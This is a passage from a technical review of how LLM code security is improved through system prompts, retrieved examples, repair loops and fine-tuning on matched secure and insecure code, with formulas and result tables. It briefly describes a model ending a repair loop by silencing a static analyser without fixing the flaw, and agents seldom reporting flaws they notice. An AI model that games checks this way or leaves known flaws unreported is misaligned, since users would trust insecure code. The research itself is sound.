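A system prompt is text that the tool places ahead of every request. In *LLM-CSEC*, Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan (2025) gave each model two system prompts in turn. One was "You are a helpful assistant", and the other described the model as good at keeping things safe online and at writing secure code.

A rules file does a similar job for a single project. It is a text file in the project's folder, such as `CLAUDE.md` for Claude Code or `AGENTS.md` for other agents, that the agent loads at the start of every session. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, 2026) points out that Anthropic describes the file as context rather than enforced configuration, so an agent may ignore it. Most rules files leave security out. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) cites one study that found security-related content in 14.8% of 2,303 such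 files, and another that found that about 4.4% of the instructions in 12,110 files for the editor Cursor concerned security.

### Hints that name the flaw

A general reminder to write secure code can work unchanged for every task, so a company could put it in its system prompt. Users' requests would still not mention security, and a test using those requests would measure the default security of the whole product.

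A hint that names the tested flaw might tell the model to avoid SQL injection when it writes a function that looks up a user by name. Whoever writes the hint has to know in advance what the security test checks, and the model no longer has to notice the danger itself. The score then measures whether the model can write the protection, not whether it does so by default.

*BaxBench* compared three prompts: one with no security reminder, one with a general reminder to follow security best practices, and one with specific instructions against every vulnerability associated with the scenario. It describes the last as unrealistic and uses it only to estimate the most that prompting could achieve. The specific instructions gave every model its highest joint pass rate, but they usually reduced the number of working applications. The general reminder considerably improved the results of the three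 reasoning models (o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1) and made no significant difference to the others. In a few scenarios, such as a discussion forum, reminders changed the answers from mostly insecure to almost entirely secure, so the models could already write secure code for those scenarios but usually didn't without a reminder.

Protections also make a program longer, which gives the model more to get wrong. Working applications that withstood the exploits had on average 5.9% more tokens than those that did not. For the calculator, where the insecure shortcut is a single call to `eval`, the difference was 15.1%.

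Zhao and colleagues tested hints on SusVibes, using SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet. In one version, the agent first chose the CWE types that seemed relevant from a list of those in the benchmark. In another, the prompt named the CWE type that the task tested. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Security instruction | Works | Works and secure | Insecure share of working code |
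| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light general reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Agent chooses likely CWE types first | 50.0% | 14.5% | 71% |
| Prompt names the tested CWE type | 55.4% | 15.1% | 73% |

The seven-point loss of function occurred only when the agent chose which types of security risk to consider. It picked an average of 7.2 types per task, although a task has only about 1.1, and it still often missed the right one. Considering so many irrelevant risks may explain why fewer features worked. Under this instruction, some insecure features became secure, but some previously secure ones stopped working.

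Even naming the right flaw for the agent added only about six secure solutions in 186 tasks. Forgetting about security is therefore probably not the main obstacle in a large project. The agent also has to work out where the protection belongs and write it without breaking anything else.

### General reminders

The measured effect of a general security reminder ranges from almost nothing to a large improvement. Blain and Noiseux found one of the smallest effects. They repeated 50 of their prompts on five models, adding a system prompt that asked for security best practices and guards against integer overflow. The share of vulnerable programs fell from 64.8% (162 of 250) to 60.8% (152 of 250). Mistral Large improved by 12 points and GPT-4o by eight, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved by two points and Llama 3.3 70B got worse by two, a difference of one program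 each.

Security improved slightly in authentication and cryptography code but barely changed in memory allocation code, even though the prompt mentioned overflow. This may be partly because the checker can also flag multiplications that no attacker could influence.

Newer agents respond more strongly to security instructions. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* added one sentence asking agents to follow security best practices and avoid common vulnerabilities. The joint pass rate for web backends built from scratch rose substantially for all three models tested (Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3).

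Insecure code already in a project still influenced new code despite the reminder. In the C and C++ tasks, the reminder raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 91% to 100% when similar code elsewhere in the project was secure, and from 42% to 68% when that code was insecure. Success means that the project compiled and one known attack failed, so these figures do not show whether the new code worked as intended.

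The experiment also included a warning not to carry over bugs from existing code. The warning narrowed the gap between secure and insecure projects more than the general reminder did for the two OpenAI models, but less for the other three. In the backend tasks, agents told to be careful also gained less from secure neighbouring code than agents told to follow its style. The agents told to be careful seem to have relied less on all existing code, whether or not it was secure.

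### More detailed instructions

More detailed instructions do not reliably produce more secure code. *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026), a report from the security company IOActive, tested nine models on 730 prompts with six levels of instruction. The scores give partial credit for incomplete protections, and higher is better.

| Model | None | "Write secure code" | Threat named | Principles | Code examples | Self-review |
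| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.9% | 61.7% | 59.9% | 60.5% | 61.8% | 61.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.3% | 59.1% | 58.2% | 60.7% | 59.8% | 61.9% |
| GPT-4 (also listed as GPT-4o) | 56.8% | 55.0% | 55.8% | 56.2% | 59.0% | 57.8% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 54.1% | 51.1% | 54.2% | 54.5% | 59.0% | 54.2% |
| Qwen 3 Coder 30B | 55.6% | 54.6% | 55.6% | 56.8% | 58.6% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3% | 51.0% | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.8% | 53.5% |
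| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 57.0% | 51.8% | 54.1% | 55.2% | 56.3% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 61.5% | 58.2% | 58.2% | 57.9% | 59.5% | 60.5% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 60.3% | 53.9% | 54.5% | 55.2% | 56.0% | 53.6% |

The two Claude models improved with every kind of security instruction. The other seven did worse when the prompt added only "write secure code", and three older open-weight models did best with no security instruction. Flood recommends leaving security out of prompts for all locally run models, but two of them, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 Coder, scored highest with examples of secure and insecure code.

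These scores need caution because they come from automated detectors and do not measure whether the code works. In the main test, the 15-billion-parameter StarCoder2 ranked above GPT-5.4, possibly because code that does less contains less for the detectors to flag.

The application around the model made a larger difference than any instruction in the table. GPT-5.4 scored 59.5% when called directly and 78.7% in OpenAI's Codex app. Adding a "security skill", a package of specialised instructions, raised the score to 83.8%. Codex can also edit files and run commands, so the 19-point gain from the app may not come from its instructions.

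### Counting repairs and regressions

An average can hide secure answers that become insecure. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios*, therefore compared answers in pairs. Eight models answered 1,350 requests in nine languages, each in an original version and a version with added security guidance, five times per version. Static analysers and expert reviewers labelled every answer vulnerable or secure. A repair is a pair in which only the second answer is secure, and a regression is a pair in which only the first is. The net gain is then

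net gain = repairs − regressions

with each expressed as a share of all pairs. This equals the fall in the vulnerable share, because pairs with two vulnerable answers or two secure ones cancel out.

Without the guidance, more than 56% of every model's answers were vulnerable. The guidance reduced the vulnerable share by 37% for Qwen3-4B and by 45% for Claude Sonnet 4. It helped least with requests that conflicted with security, such as a request for a program that skips certificate checks. For these requests, regressions reached 19% and the net gain fell to 12 points.

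The 19% regression rate could arise by chance when a model writes each answer afresh, even if the guidance did not damage secure code. The vulnerable share in this group was 52% before the guidance, so a net improvement of 12 points leaves 40% afterwards. If the two answers in a pair were independent, the expected share of regressions would be 48% × 40%, or about 19%. This calculation assumes that all the figures are averages for the group. Santos de Moura and colleagues saw a similar pattern with rules files that discouraged safety checks. Security differed in 30 of 204 pairs of completions with and without a file, 15 in each direction.

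In the example that Ma and colleagues print, the original prompt already asks for secure code, so the baseline may not be neutral about security. The second version adds a list of Python-specific risks. When requests conflicted with security, they rewrote the specification, which a fixed system prompt cannot do.

### Letting a program write the system prompt

Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SecureForge*, automated the search for a good system prompt. For each model, their method works in three steps:

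1. It looks for ordinary requests that lead to flawed code. A language model writes realistic coding tasks based on MITRE's examples for 25 CWE types and removes any mention of vulnerabilities. The model under test answers each task, and the method keeps tasks for which Semgrep flags the answer. This gives 20 tasks per type, half of them reserved for the final evaluation.
2. It turns the other half into a larger and more varied set. A language model rewrites a task so that it exercises the same skills in a new setting, then rewrites the result, and so on for 32 recorded steps. After each rewrite, the method estimates how often the new task produces flagged code.
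3. It improves the system prompt. The model under test writes code for these tasks, and Semgrep supplies the type and line number of each flaw it finds. GPT-5.4 reads this feedback and proposes a revised system prompt. An algorithm called GEPA keeps the most successful candidates and repeats the process.

The second step uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method for sampling from a distribution that is too complicated to calculate directly. Let p(x) be the probability that task x produces flagged code. The chain moves from task x to its rewrite x′ with probability

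min(1, p(x′) / p(x))

The chain always accepts a rewrite that fails more often than the current task, but if the current task fails 40% of the time and the rewrite 20%, it accepts the rewrite only half the time. The chain therefore spends most of its time on risky tasks, and because each rewrite starts from the previous one, the tasks drift away from the original. In a comparison, this method was up to twice as successful at finding new risky tasks as repeatedly rephrasing the original task.

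Einstein and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and compared the optimised prompts with a plain request for code, a "secure" prompt and a prompt with CWE information. Even with CWE information, 23% of programs contained a flaw that Semgrep detected, and about 13% contained one and still passed the functional tests. The optimised prompts reduced the vulnerability rate by up to 48%, with little change in the share of programs that passed the functional tests. They also helped on 203 Python tasks drawn from real conversations with coding agents, where the joint pass rate rose by up to 13.5%. The main exceptions were code injection and missing authentication. A missing login check may depend on design decisions that are not visible in a single file.

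The competing prompts were weak. The "secure" prompt, as printed, asks for production code with debugging switched off and does not mention security. The CWE prompt adds that the code should be secure and will be checked for CWEs by static analysis. A more carefully written human prompt might have closed part of the gap.

Einstein and colleagues also used Semgrep both to guide the optimisation and to evaluate the result, without a separate checker. Gains measured this way mostly failed an independent check in Lunghi and colleagues' tests, so some of the reduction may come from code that avoids Semgrep's patterns without being safer.

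The method chose tasks that had already produced flagged code, so the 23% is not a rate for everyday requests. Some tasks also include requests such as to sanitise input, so they are not strictly security-agnostic.

A prompt optimised for one model may not help another, so a company would have to repeat the search for each new model. Einstein and colleagues put the average cost at $150, but their own figures of 50 million tokens at $15 per million come to $750.

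### Retrieved examples

A retrieval system searches a collection of security knowledge for material that suits the current request and adds only that material to the prompt, whereas a fixed prompt has to cover every kind of request. SecCoder, an early retrieval method published in 2024, looked for a secure piece of code similar to the request and added it to the prompt as an example.

Similar programs can have different flaws, and one program can have several. CodeGuarder, the method in *Give LLMs a Security Course* (2025), so splits a request into smaller tasks, runs a separate search for each and prioritizes flaws that models often produce. *RESCUE* (2025) condenses raw security documents into guidelines and short code examples before searching them. It raised the joint pass rate by an average of 4.8 points across six models.

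*SEEK* (Gadey, Tohn and colleagues, 2026) searches by the security flaw a request is likely to cause. In one example, Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, had to complete a C program that lists the contents of a directory named by the user. It inserted the name into an `ls` command and passed the result to the system's command shell, so a user could run a second command by typing it after the name and a semicolon.

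Before the model writes any code, SEEK uses a language model, called the planner, to predict which CWE types the request might lead to. For each type, the planner describes the likely mistake and writes a short vulnerable snippet. SEEK compares these descriptions and snippets with 964 real vulnerabilities and their fixes, organized by the relationships between CWE types. It searches only the predicted type and the more specific types below it, and keeps at most four matches. A second agent rejects irrelevant material and can make the planner try again once. SEEK then adds a description of each fix to the prompt, along with the repaired code if it is in the right programming language. If nothing suitable remains, the model gets the original request.

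On CodeGuard+, SEEK raised Gemma 4 31B's joint pass rate from 64.7% to 77.5%. Replacing its CWE structure with ordinary similarity search lowered the rate to 73.4%, so the structure accounts for about four of the 13 points gained. SEEK also scored 85.2% on 13 CWE types for which its collection had no directly linked fix. That is above its overall average, so these tasks may be easier, although Gadey and colleagues take the score as evidence that knowledge carries over from related types.

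SEEK's planner and the SusVibes agent that chose its own CWE types both have to predict the flaw from the request. SEEK's larger gain may come from the retrieved fixes and the second agent's filtering, or from its tasks, which are single functions instead of features in large projects. The planner was always Gemma 4 31B, even when a different model wrote the code, so some models received advice from another model as well as retrieved examples.

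### Check and repair

A repair loop starts after the model has written its code. Suppose the model returns the version of `find_user` that joins strings. A static analyser might report that line 2 builds an SQL query from a variable and label the problem CWE-89. The coding tool sends this report back to the model, which replaces the joined string with a placeholder and passes the name separately. The analyser runs again and finds nothing, so the coding tool shows the code to the user.

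Einstein and colleagues tested a repair loop with OpenAI's models. After each Semgrep warning, the model received the line number and rewrote the program, until Semgrep found nothing or the model had retried more than 36 times. With the optimised system prompt, a few rounds left fewer flagged programs than 30 rounds with any of the other prompts.

The loop stops when the analyser has no more warnings, but the code may still be insecure. In Peng and colleagues' redirect example, a model could end the loop by moving the domain name into a variable, which silences CodeQL without fixing anything. A repair can also break the program, as happened to nearly all of DeepSeek's working web applications under FDSP. A loop that does not repeat the functional tests would count the broken program as a success.

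A tool can also ask the model to review its own code, which requires no analyser. Agents often recognise flaws in their own code when asked, but in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* they rarely mentioned them unprompted. Claude Opus 5.5 warned of the tested flaw in 11.8% of its final messages about vulnerable code, and GPT-6 Astra never did. An automatic review could therefore reveal flaws that users would not otherwise hear about. The experiment did not measure whether agents could repair the flaws they found.

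IOActive's results suggest that revision can also make code worse. In the self-review condition, where models had to check and fix their own output, seven of the nine models scored lower than they did with code examples. Four of the nine, all older open-weight models, scored lower than they did with no security instruction. The conditions also differed in wording, so revision may not be the only cause. But a model that can't tell safe code from flawed code, like those Wiryadi tested, may rewrite both, so each further round of revision could remove a protection that was already there.

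## Fine-tuning on matched secure and insecure code

System prompts, retrieved examples and repair loops don't change the model, so they give no protection when someone calls the model without them. Fine-tuning changes the code the model writes by default. The simplest approach trains only on secure programs, but most of a secure program has nothing to do with security. If every token counts equally in training, the model mostly learns function names, formatting and other routine code.

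Matched pairs help to isolate the part that matters. A matched pair is two versions of one program, one with a flaw and one without, so the code they share cannot explain the difference in security. He, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, give an example adapted from a real fix on GitHub. The request is for a Python function that generates a key for RSA, a widely used encryption method. The two answers have the same import, function header and return statement, and differ only in one number:

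```python
key = RSA.generate(bits=1024)   # insecure
key = RSA.generate(bits=2048)   # secure
```

The recommended minimum key length is 2,048 bits, and a shorter key is an instance of CWE-326, inadequate encryption strength. Most pairs in the same dataset are more complicated, but the changed tokens still make up only about 9% of the code on average.

A program that compares the two versions can produce a mask, a list with a 1 for each changed token and a 0 for every other token. Training then tries to reduce a number called the loss. For the secure version, a masked loss is

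L = −Σ m_t · log P(x_t | x_<t)

Here x_t is token number t, x_<t is all the text before it, P is the probability the model gives to that token, and m_t is the mask. If the model gives 2048 a probability of 0.3 (counting the number as one token), the loss is −log 0.3, or 1.20. At a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. The import and the return statement add nothing to the loss, whatever their probabilities.

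This assumes that the two versions differ only in security. If the programmer who fixed the key length also renamed a variable, the mask marks the new name too, and training makes the model more likely to use it.

### SVEN

He and Vechev (2023) introduced SVEN in *Large Language Models for Code*, and several later methods adopted its masks. SVEN leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns a prefix, a short series of vectors that the model processes as if they came before the user's prompt. The prefix has about 0.1% as many parameters as the model. It works somewhat like a system prompt, but training sets its vectors directly, so they need not correspond to any words. A written comment stating that the following code is secure had no effect on CodeGen, the early open-weight model in the main experiments.

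SVEN trains two prefixes together, one on the secure versions and one on the insecure versions. The insecure prefix provides a contrast during training, and a developer who wants secure code can delete it afterwards. For a secure program, the loss has three terms:

L_LM = −Σ m_t · log P(x_t | x_<t, sec)

L_CT = −Σ m_t · log [ P(x_t | x_<t, sec) / (P(x_t | x_<t, sec) + P(x_t | x_<t, vul)) ]

L_KL = Σ (1 − m_t) · KL( P(· | x_<t, sec) ‖ P(· | x_<t) )

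L = L_LM + w_CT · L_CT + w_KL · L_KL

The labels sec and vul show which prefix is in use, and P without a label is the original model's probability. The language-model term, L_LM, raises the probability of the secure tokens. The contrastive term, L_CT, makes them more probable with the secure prefix than with the insecure one. If both prefixes give a token the same probability, the fraction is 1/2 and the token adds 0.69 to the loss. If the secure prefix makes the token nine times as probable as the insecure prefix does, it adds 0.11.

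The third term, L_KL, protects the model's ability to write working code by keeping its behaviour close to the original on unchanged tokens only. It uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The weights w_CT and w_KL set the balance between the terms. For the version of CodeGen with 2.7 billion parameters, He and Vechev chose 4 and 1.6 respectively. A higher w_CT made the model noticeably worse at general programming, and a higher w_KL reduced the security gain.

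Many fixes only add code, so a character-by-character comparison marks nothing in the insecure version, and the model learns nothing from that version. For example, one pair in SVEN's data fixes a cross-site scripting flaw by wrapping a web page's content in `markupsafe.escape`, a function that makes scripts harmless. SVEN's masks therefore mark changed characters in secure programs and whole changed lines in insecure ones. This combination gave better results than using either kind of mask for both.

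He and Vechev trained SVEN on pairs of secure and insecure code in Python, C and C++ that covered nine CWE types, and tested it on 18 scenarios with the same types of flaw. With the 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen, the secure share of distinct, valid programs rose from 59.1% to 92.3%. They tested whether the model's code worked separately, on HumanEval, a general set of programming problems with tests, where the share of correct first answers fell from 14.0% to 11.7%. That is a loss of about one working answer in six, though the paper describes the results as a close match. Fu and colleagues tested function and security on the same programs and showed that the security rate also overstates what a user would get.

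### SafeCoder

SVEN was designed for models that complete unfinished code. He and colleagues designed SafeCoder for models that follow instructions. Developers usually produce these by instruction tuning, a stage of fine-tuning on example requests and answers, and SafeCoder adds security pairs to that stage. At each step, training draws an example at random from the combined collection. If it is an ordinary request and answer, the model learns from every token of the answer. If it is a security pair, the loss is L_sec + L_vul, where

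L_sec = −Σ m_t · log P(s_t | s_<t, i)

L_vul = −Σ n_t · log(1 − P(v_t | v_<t, i))

Here, i is the request, s is the secure answer with mask m, and v is the insecure answer with mask n. L_sec is the masked loss from the RSA example. L_vul is called an unlikelihood loss because it falls as the flawed tokens become less probable. The token 1024 adds 1.20 to this loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.7, and 0.11 if the probability is 0.1. L_vul alone would not teach the model what to write instead, since the lost probability could as easily go to 512.

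SafeCoder has no KL term and relies on the ordinary examples to preserve the model's other abilities. When He and colleagues trained SVEN and SafeCoder on the same data, SVEN traded function for security or security for function, depending on its KL weight, while SafeCoder did well on both. The table compares instruction tuning with and without SafeCoder, with security measured by CodeQL on 60 scenarios.

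| Model | Secure share, without → with SafeCoder | HumanEval first answers correct, without → with SafeCoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| StarCoder-1B | 62.9% → 92.1% | 20.4% → 19.4% |
| StarCoder-3B | 68.3% → 93.0% | 30.7% → 28.0% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 66.6% → 91.2% | 36.8% → 35.9% |
| Phi-2 | 69.9% → 90.9% | 48.3% → 46.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.2% → 89.2% | 13.3% → 11.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.1% → 89.6% | 35.2% → 33.7% |

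All six models lost one to three points on HumanEval. On MBPP, a similar problem set, Phi-2 gained almost six points, CodeLlama lost almost three and the other four barely changed. The paper calls this "security-for-free", which is roughly fair for general programming puzzles. On tasks that involve security, however, Peng and colleagues found that SafeCoder training halved the share of CodeLlama's programs that worked. Later re-tests, such as *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025), therefore check whether the same code both works and is secure.

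He and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, which gives the most direct evidence that the changed tokens carry the security signal. Without the masks that restrict the loss to those tokens, the secure share fell from 92.1% to 79.9% for StarCoder-1B and from 90.9% to 80.3% for Phi-2. Without the unlikelihood loss, the shares were 87.0% and 79.0%. The largest drop, to 74.1% and 69.2%, came from training only on SVEN's pairs, without those collected for SafeCoder.

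### HexaCoder

Published security fixes are scarce for many types of flaw, and functions taken from them often lack the import lines they need to run. *HexaCoder* (Hajipour, Schönherr and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to write the secure half of each pair. The insecure half came from 2,042 programs written by older models, each with a flaw confirmed by CodeQL. GPT-4 received each program with CodeQL's report of the flaw and a hint on how to fix that type, adapted mainly from MITRE's advice. It explained the problem and then rewrote the program. If CodeQL found no flaws in the new version, the two programs became a pair.

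This produced 1,776 pairs, a success rate of 87%. In a smaller trial with five types of flaw, GPT-4 fixed 43% of the programs without any report, 63% with CodeQL's report, and 84% with both the report and the hint.

Many of the repairs needed a new import. For example, GPT-4 imported the `escape` function from Flask, a Python web framework, to stop a script from running in a page. But when a model completes a file, the import lines are already in place above the point where it starts writing. HexaCoder therefore generates code in two steps. The model is first given only the import lines and can add to them. It is then given the whole prompt with the extended imports and writes the code. Training applies the masked loss to the secure versions and uses the insecure versions only to create the masks.

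Hajipour and colleagues tested a CodeGen model with about two billion parameters on CodeLMSec, a set of prompts designed to provoke flaws. With five answers per prompt, the original model produced 456 vulnerable programs, the SVEN-trained version 368 and the HexaCoder version 65. HumanEval scores fell slightly. On the newer DeepSeek-Coder-V2, with 16 billion parameters, HexaCoder reduced the number of vulnerable programs from 522 to 117, and the HumanEval score rose slightly.

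The import step accounted for much of the gain. In a test of the smallest CodeGen on the Python prompts, training alone reduced the number of vulnerable programs from 281 to 174, and adding the import step reduced it to 81. Without training, the import step didn't help (291 vulnerable programs), because the model hadn't learned to use the suitable libraries.

Average pass rates for log injection in Veracode's tests have barely moved from 12%, but fine-tuning can make the flaw much less common. HexaCoder, whose data included 178 repaired examples of log injection, reduced the number of CodeGen's Python programs with the flaw from 50 to 9. SVEN, whose data had no such examples, reduced it only to 47. Models may therefore leave out this protection partly because they have seen too few examples of it, and not only because they cannot trace where a value came from.

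But Hajipour and colleagues used CodeQL both to select the pairs and to grade the results, which may exaggerate the gain. Nobody tested whether GPT-4's repairs preserved what the programs did. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the repairs did so, and point instead to the stable HumanEval scores.

SVEN, SafeCoder and HexaCoder are now mainly of historical interest. The models trained with these methods had at most 16 billion parameters, and newer models have long since replaced them. Researchers moved on to preference training, which directly compares the secure and insecure versions of a program, and then to reinforcement learning.

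### Preference training

The standard preference method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023. Researchers use it for many purposes besides security. Applied to secure and insecure code, its loss is

L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β · log(π_θ(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β · log(π_θ(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)) ) ]

The symbols are:

- x is the request, y⁺ the secure answer and y⁻ the insecure one.
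- π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer y, and θ stands for the parameters that training adjusts.
- π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before training.
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- β is a positive number. The higher it is, the more closely training keeps the model to the frozen copy.
- E is the average over all pairs in the dataset.

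At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the secure answer and halves that of the insecure one, the difference between the logarithms becomes log 4, σ is 0.8 and the loss is 0.22. As this difference grows, the loss approaches zero and training changes the model less, which helps preserve its other abilities.

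That protection is incomplete, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. The loss can fall even if both answers become less probable, as long as the insecure one drops more. The probability they lose goes to other code, which may not work.

ProSec uses preference training to secure a model that has already been through its developer's full training, whereas SafeCoder has to run during instruction tuning. Ordinary coding requests produce too few flaws to train on, so ProSec has a language model use the CWE list to invent programming scenarios in which a given flaw is likely. The model being trained then writes both the vulnerable code and the corrected versions, so the pairs target mistakes that this particular model makes.

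Some of ProSec's pairs favour the corrected code over the vulnerable code. Others favour the model's normal code and are meant to preserve function, since a model trained only on corrections might add unnecessary security checks. It is uncertain how well this works. In tests by Wu and colleagues, ProSec training halved CodeLlama-7B's Effective Safety Rate, which combines function and safety. They report drops of 14% to 54% across the earlier training methods they compared.

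### Localized Preference Optimization

DPO compares whole programs, even when a pair differs in only a few tokens. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, calls it a "blunt instrument" for such local flaws. Shared tokens before the first difference have the same probabilities in both programs, so they cancel out in the DPO formula. After that point, the preceding text differs, so shared tokens no longer cancel and training adjusts their probabilities too, although they have no bearing on security. If the fix adds an import on the first line, this affects almost the whole program.

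Saqib, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, put SVEN's idea of a mask into the preference loss. They call the result Localized Preference Optimization (LPO):

Δ = (β/|y⁺|) · Σ m⁺_t · log π_θ(y⁺_t | …) − (β/|y⁻|) · Σ m⁻_t · log π_θ(y⁻_t | …)

L_LPO = −E[ log σ(Δ − γ) + α · Σ (1 − m⁺_t) · log π_θ(y⁺_t | …) ]

The dots stand for the request and everything written so far, |y| is the length of an answer in tokens, and m⁺ and m⁻ mark the tokens that differ. LPO uses no frozen copy of the model because it builds on SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't need one. Instead, the secure tokens have to score higher than the insecure ones by a margin, γ. The last term is ordinary training on the unmarked tokens of the secure answer, with a small weight α (0.05 in the experiments), to preserve the code's functionality.

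Saqib and colleagues combined 534 security issues from MITRE's website and analysers' manuals with 75 Python libraries that are easy to misuse. For each combination, they asked GPT-4o for a matching task, an insecure and a secure solution, and an explanation of the flaw and its fix. The resulting dataset, DiSCo, has 9,987 pairs covering 431 CWE categories, compared with 25 for SafeCoder. A model is first trained by ordinary fine-tuning to write the explanation before the secure code, so that the explanation serves as a security hint. LPO follows as a second stage.

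The table shows results for StarCoder2-7B. The insecure share is the percentage of valid programs written for SecurityEval prompts in which CodeQL or Bandit found any issue. Function is the share of first answers that were correct on HumanEval-X, a version of HumanEval.

| Training | Insecure share | First answers correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 56.3% | 33.2% |
| SafeCoder | 49.8% | 42.1% |
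| Ordinary fine-tuning on DiSCo | 31.6% | 38.2% |
| The same, then DPO | 31.8% | 38.4% |
| The same, then SimPO | 32.0% | 38.3% |
| The same, then LPO | 11.4% | 38.9% |
| LPO without the term for unmarked tokens | 8.0% | 27.4% |
| LPO without explanations | 12.2% | 18.8% |
| LPO without the first stage | 12.1% | 35.5% |

DPO and SimPO gave no improvement over ordinary fine-tuning, while LPO cut the share of insecure code by almost two thirds. Across four models and four sets of prompts, LPO had the lowest insecure share in nearly every case. It is a little suspicious that DPO and SimPO had no effect, and they might have done better with other settings. But SimPO is LPO without the masks and the last term, so the comparison supports SafeCoder's conclusion that focusing on the changed tokens helps.

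Without the term that preserves function, the model appeared even more secure but solved far fewer problems. Saqib and colleagues explain that models trained this way tend to produce code that is incoherent or cannot be parsed, which an analyser may not flag. Even with the term, LPO can reduce function. Mistral 7B solved 27.4% of the HumanEval-X problems before fine-tuning, 37.1% after ordinary fine-tuning on DiSCo, and 28.7% after LPO, which undid most of the gain. When Saqib and colleagues read the failures, they found needlessly complicated code, such as extra error handling and roundabout substitutes for simple functions that can be misused.

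StarCoder2 trained with LPO also produced a much smaller share of insecure code than two large models of the time, GPT-4o (53.2%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (46.6%), even though the prompts for the large models mentioned security. But the large models solved about 90% of the HumanEval-X problems, while StarCoder2 solved 39%. Nobody counted how many programs both worked and were secure, so the comparison does not show which model a programmer should have preferred.

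### GenSIaC and infrastructure files

Companies increasingly set up servers and networks with infrastructure as code, text files that a tool such as Ansible reads and carries out. *Evaluating and Preventing Security Smells in AI-Generated Ansible Code* (2026) points out that a bad setting in such a file can expose a system as soon as the tool applies it. Li and colleagues had examined the security of AI-written infrastructure code in 2025, although the 2026 paper states that no known work had done so.

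Li and colleagues built GenSIaC, a fine-tuning dataset for training a model to point out weaknesses in files it writes or inspects, because replacing a few tokens would not fix some of them. In one example, a file creates a database user with the password 1234, and the model cannot know where the company keeps its passwords. The dataset covers nine types of weakness, including empty passwords, services open to every network address, and downloads without an integrity check.

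They measured how well models recognised weaknesses with the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 0.549 when writing files. It reported 57.5% of the weaknesses, and 52.5% of its reports were correct. The 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama scored 0.276 when writing files and 0.303 when inspecting them. Training on GenSIaC raised its scores to 0.771 and 0.858. The share of files with valid syntax also rose, from 92.7% to 100%, and the average score for function rose from 0.79 to 0.93 out of 1. GPT-4 assigned the function scores because infrastructure files are hard to test automatically.

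These results do not measure default security. The prompt used to evaluate untrained models asked them to report any weaknesses, because they rarely mentioned weaknesses after a plain request. A warning also leaves the weakness in the file. This may be the best a model can do about a missing password, but it could correct other weaknesses, such as a download over an unencrypted connection.

### Errors in the training pairs

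*SoK* describes research on training for secure code as dominated by the question of where the training signal comes from. For matched pairs, the obvious source is the record of past security fixes on GitHub, but many commits that look like fixes are not usable. He and Vechev found three kinds of problem in existing collections:

- Some commits are not security fixes. An automated search had labelled one as a fix for unsafe file paths because its message contained the words "path" and "fix", when all it did was change a directory name.
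- Some real fixes include unrelated changes. In one, the programmer had also tidied up a function.
- Some fixes make sense only in one project. One used a safety check that exists only in tcpdump, a program for inspecting network traffic.

They inspected the commits by hand and kept 803 pairs. To test whether this selection helped, they also trained SVEN on all the pairs in those commits, about 19 times as many. That version did worse on both security and functional correctness.

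He and colleagues automated the selection for SafeCoder. They started with 145 million commits and kept the roughly 150,000 that had security keywords in their messages and changed at most 40 lines in two files. They then ran CodeQL on each project before and after the commit, and counted the commit as a fix if CodeQL found a given type of flaw before it and none of that type after. CodeQL could process only about 25,000 of the projects, mostly because the others had missing libraries, and it confirmed 1,211 fixes. Two types of flaw dominated, so the researchers rebalanced and cleaned the set, which left 465 examples. Adding SVEN's pairs brought SafeCoder's total to 1,268.

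CodeQL's confirmation removes commits like the renamed directory, but the method takes every function a commit changed, so a function changed for another reason can still be labelled as vulnerable. CodeQL can confirm only the flaws it can detect, which biases the data towards those flaws.

Language models can produce far more pairs, with errors of a different kind. When Saqib and colleagues ran CodeQL and Bandit on the supposedly secure programs in DiSCo, 37.4% still had a flaw. GPT-4o revised them once in response to the analysers' reports, which reduced the share to 12.7%. They trained StarCoder2 on several versions of the data:

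| Version of the data | Flawed "secure" programs | Insecure share after training | First answers correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No revision | 37.4% | 30.7% | 36.1% |
| One revision | 12.7% | 11.4% | 38.9% |
| One revision, flawed pairs removed | 0% | 11.7% | 37.9% |
| Three revisions | 9.4% | 12.2% | 36.5% |

A large number of wrong labels did a lot of damage, but the last 12.7% did almost none. Further revision made the training data worse because GPT-4o began to over-engineer the programs that StarCoder2 learned from.

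### Flaw types absent from training

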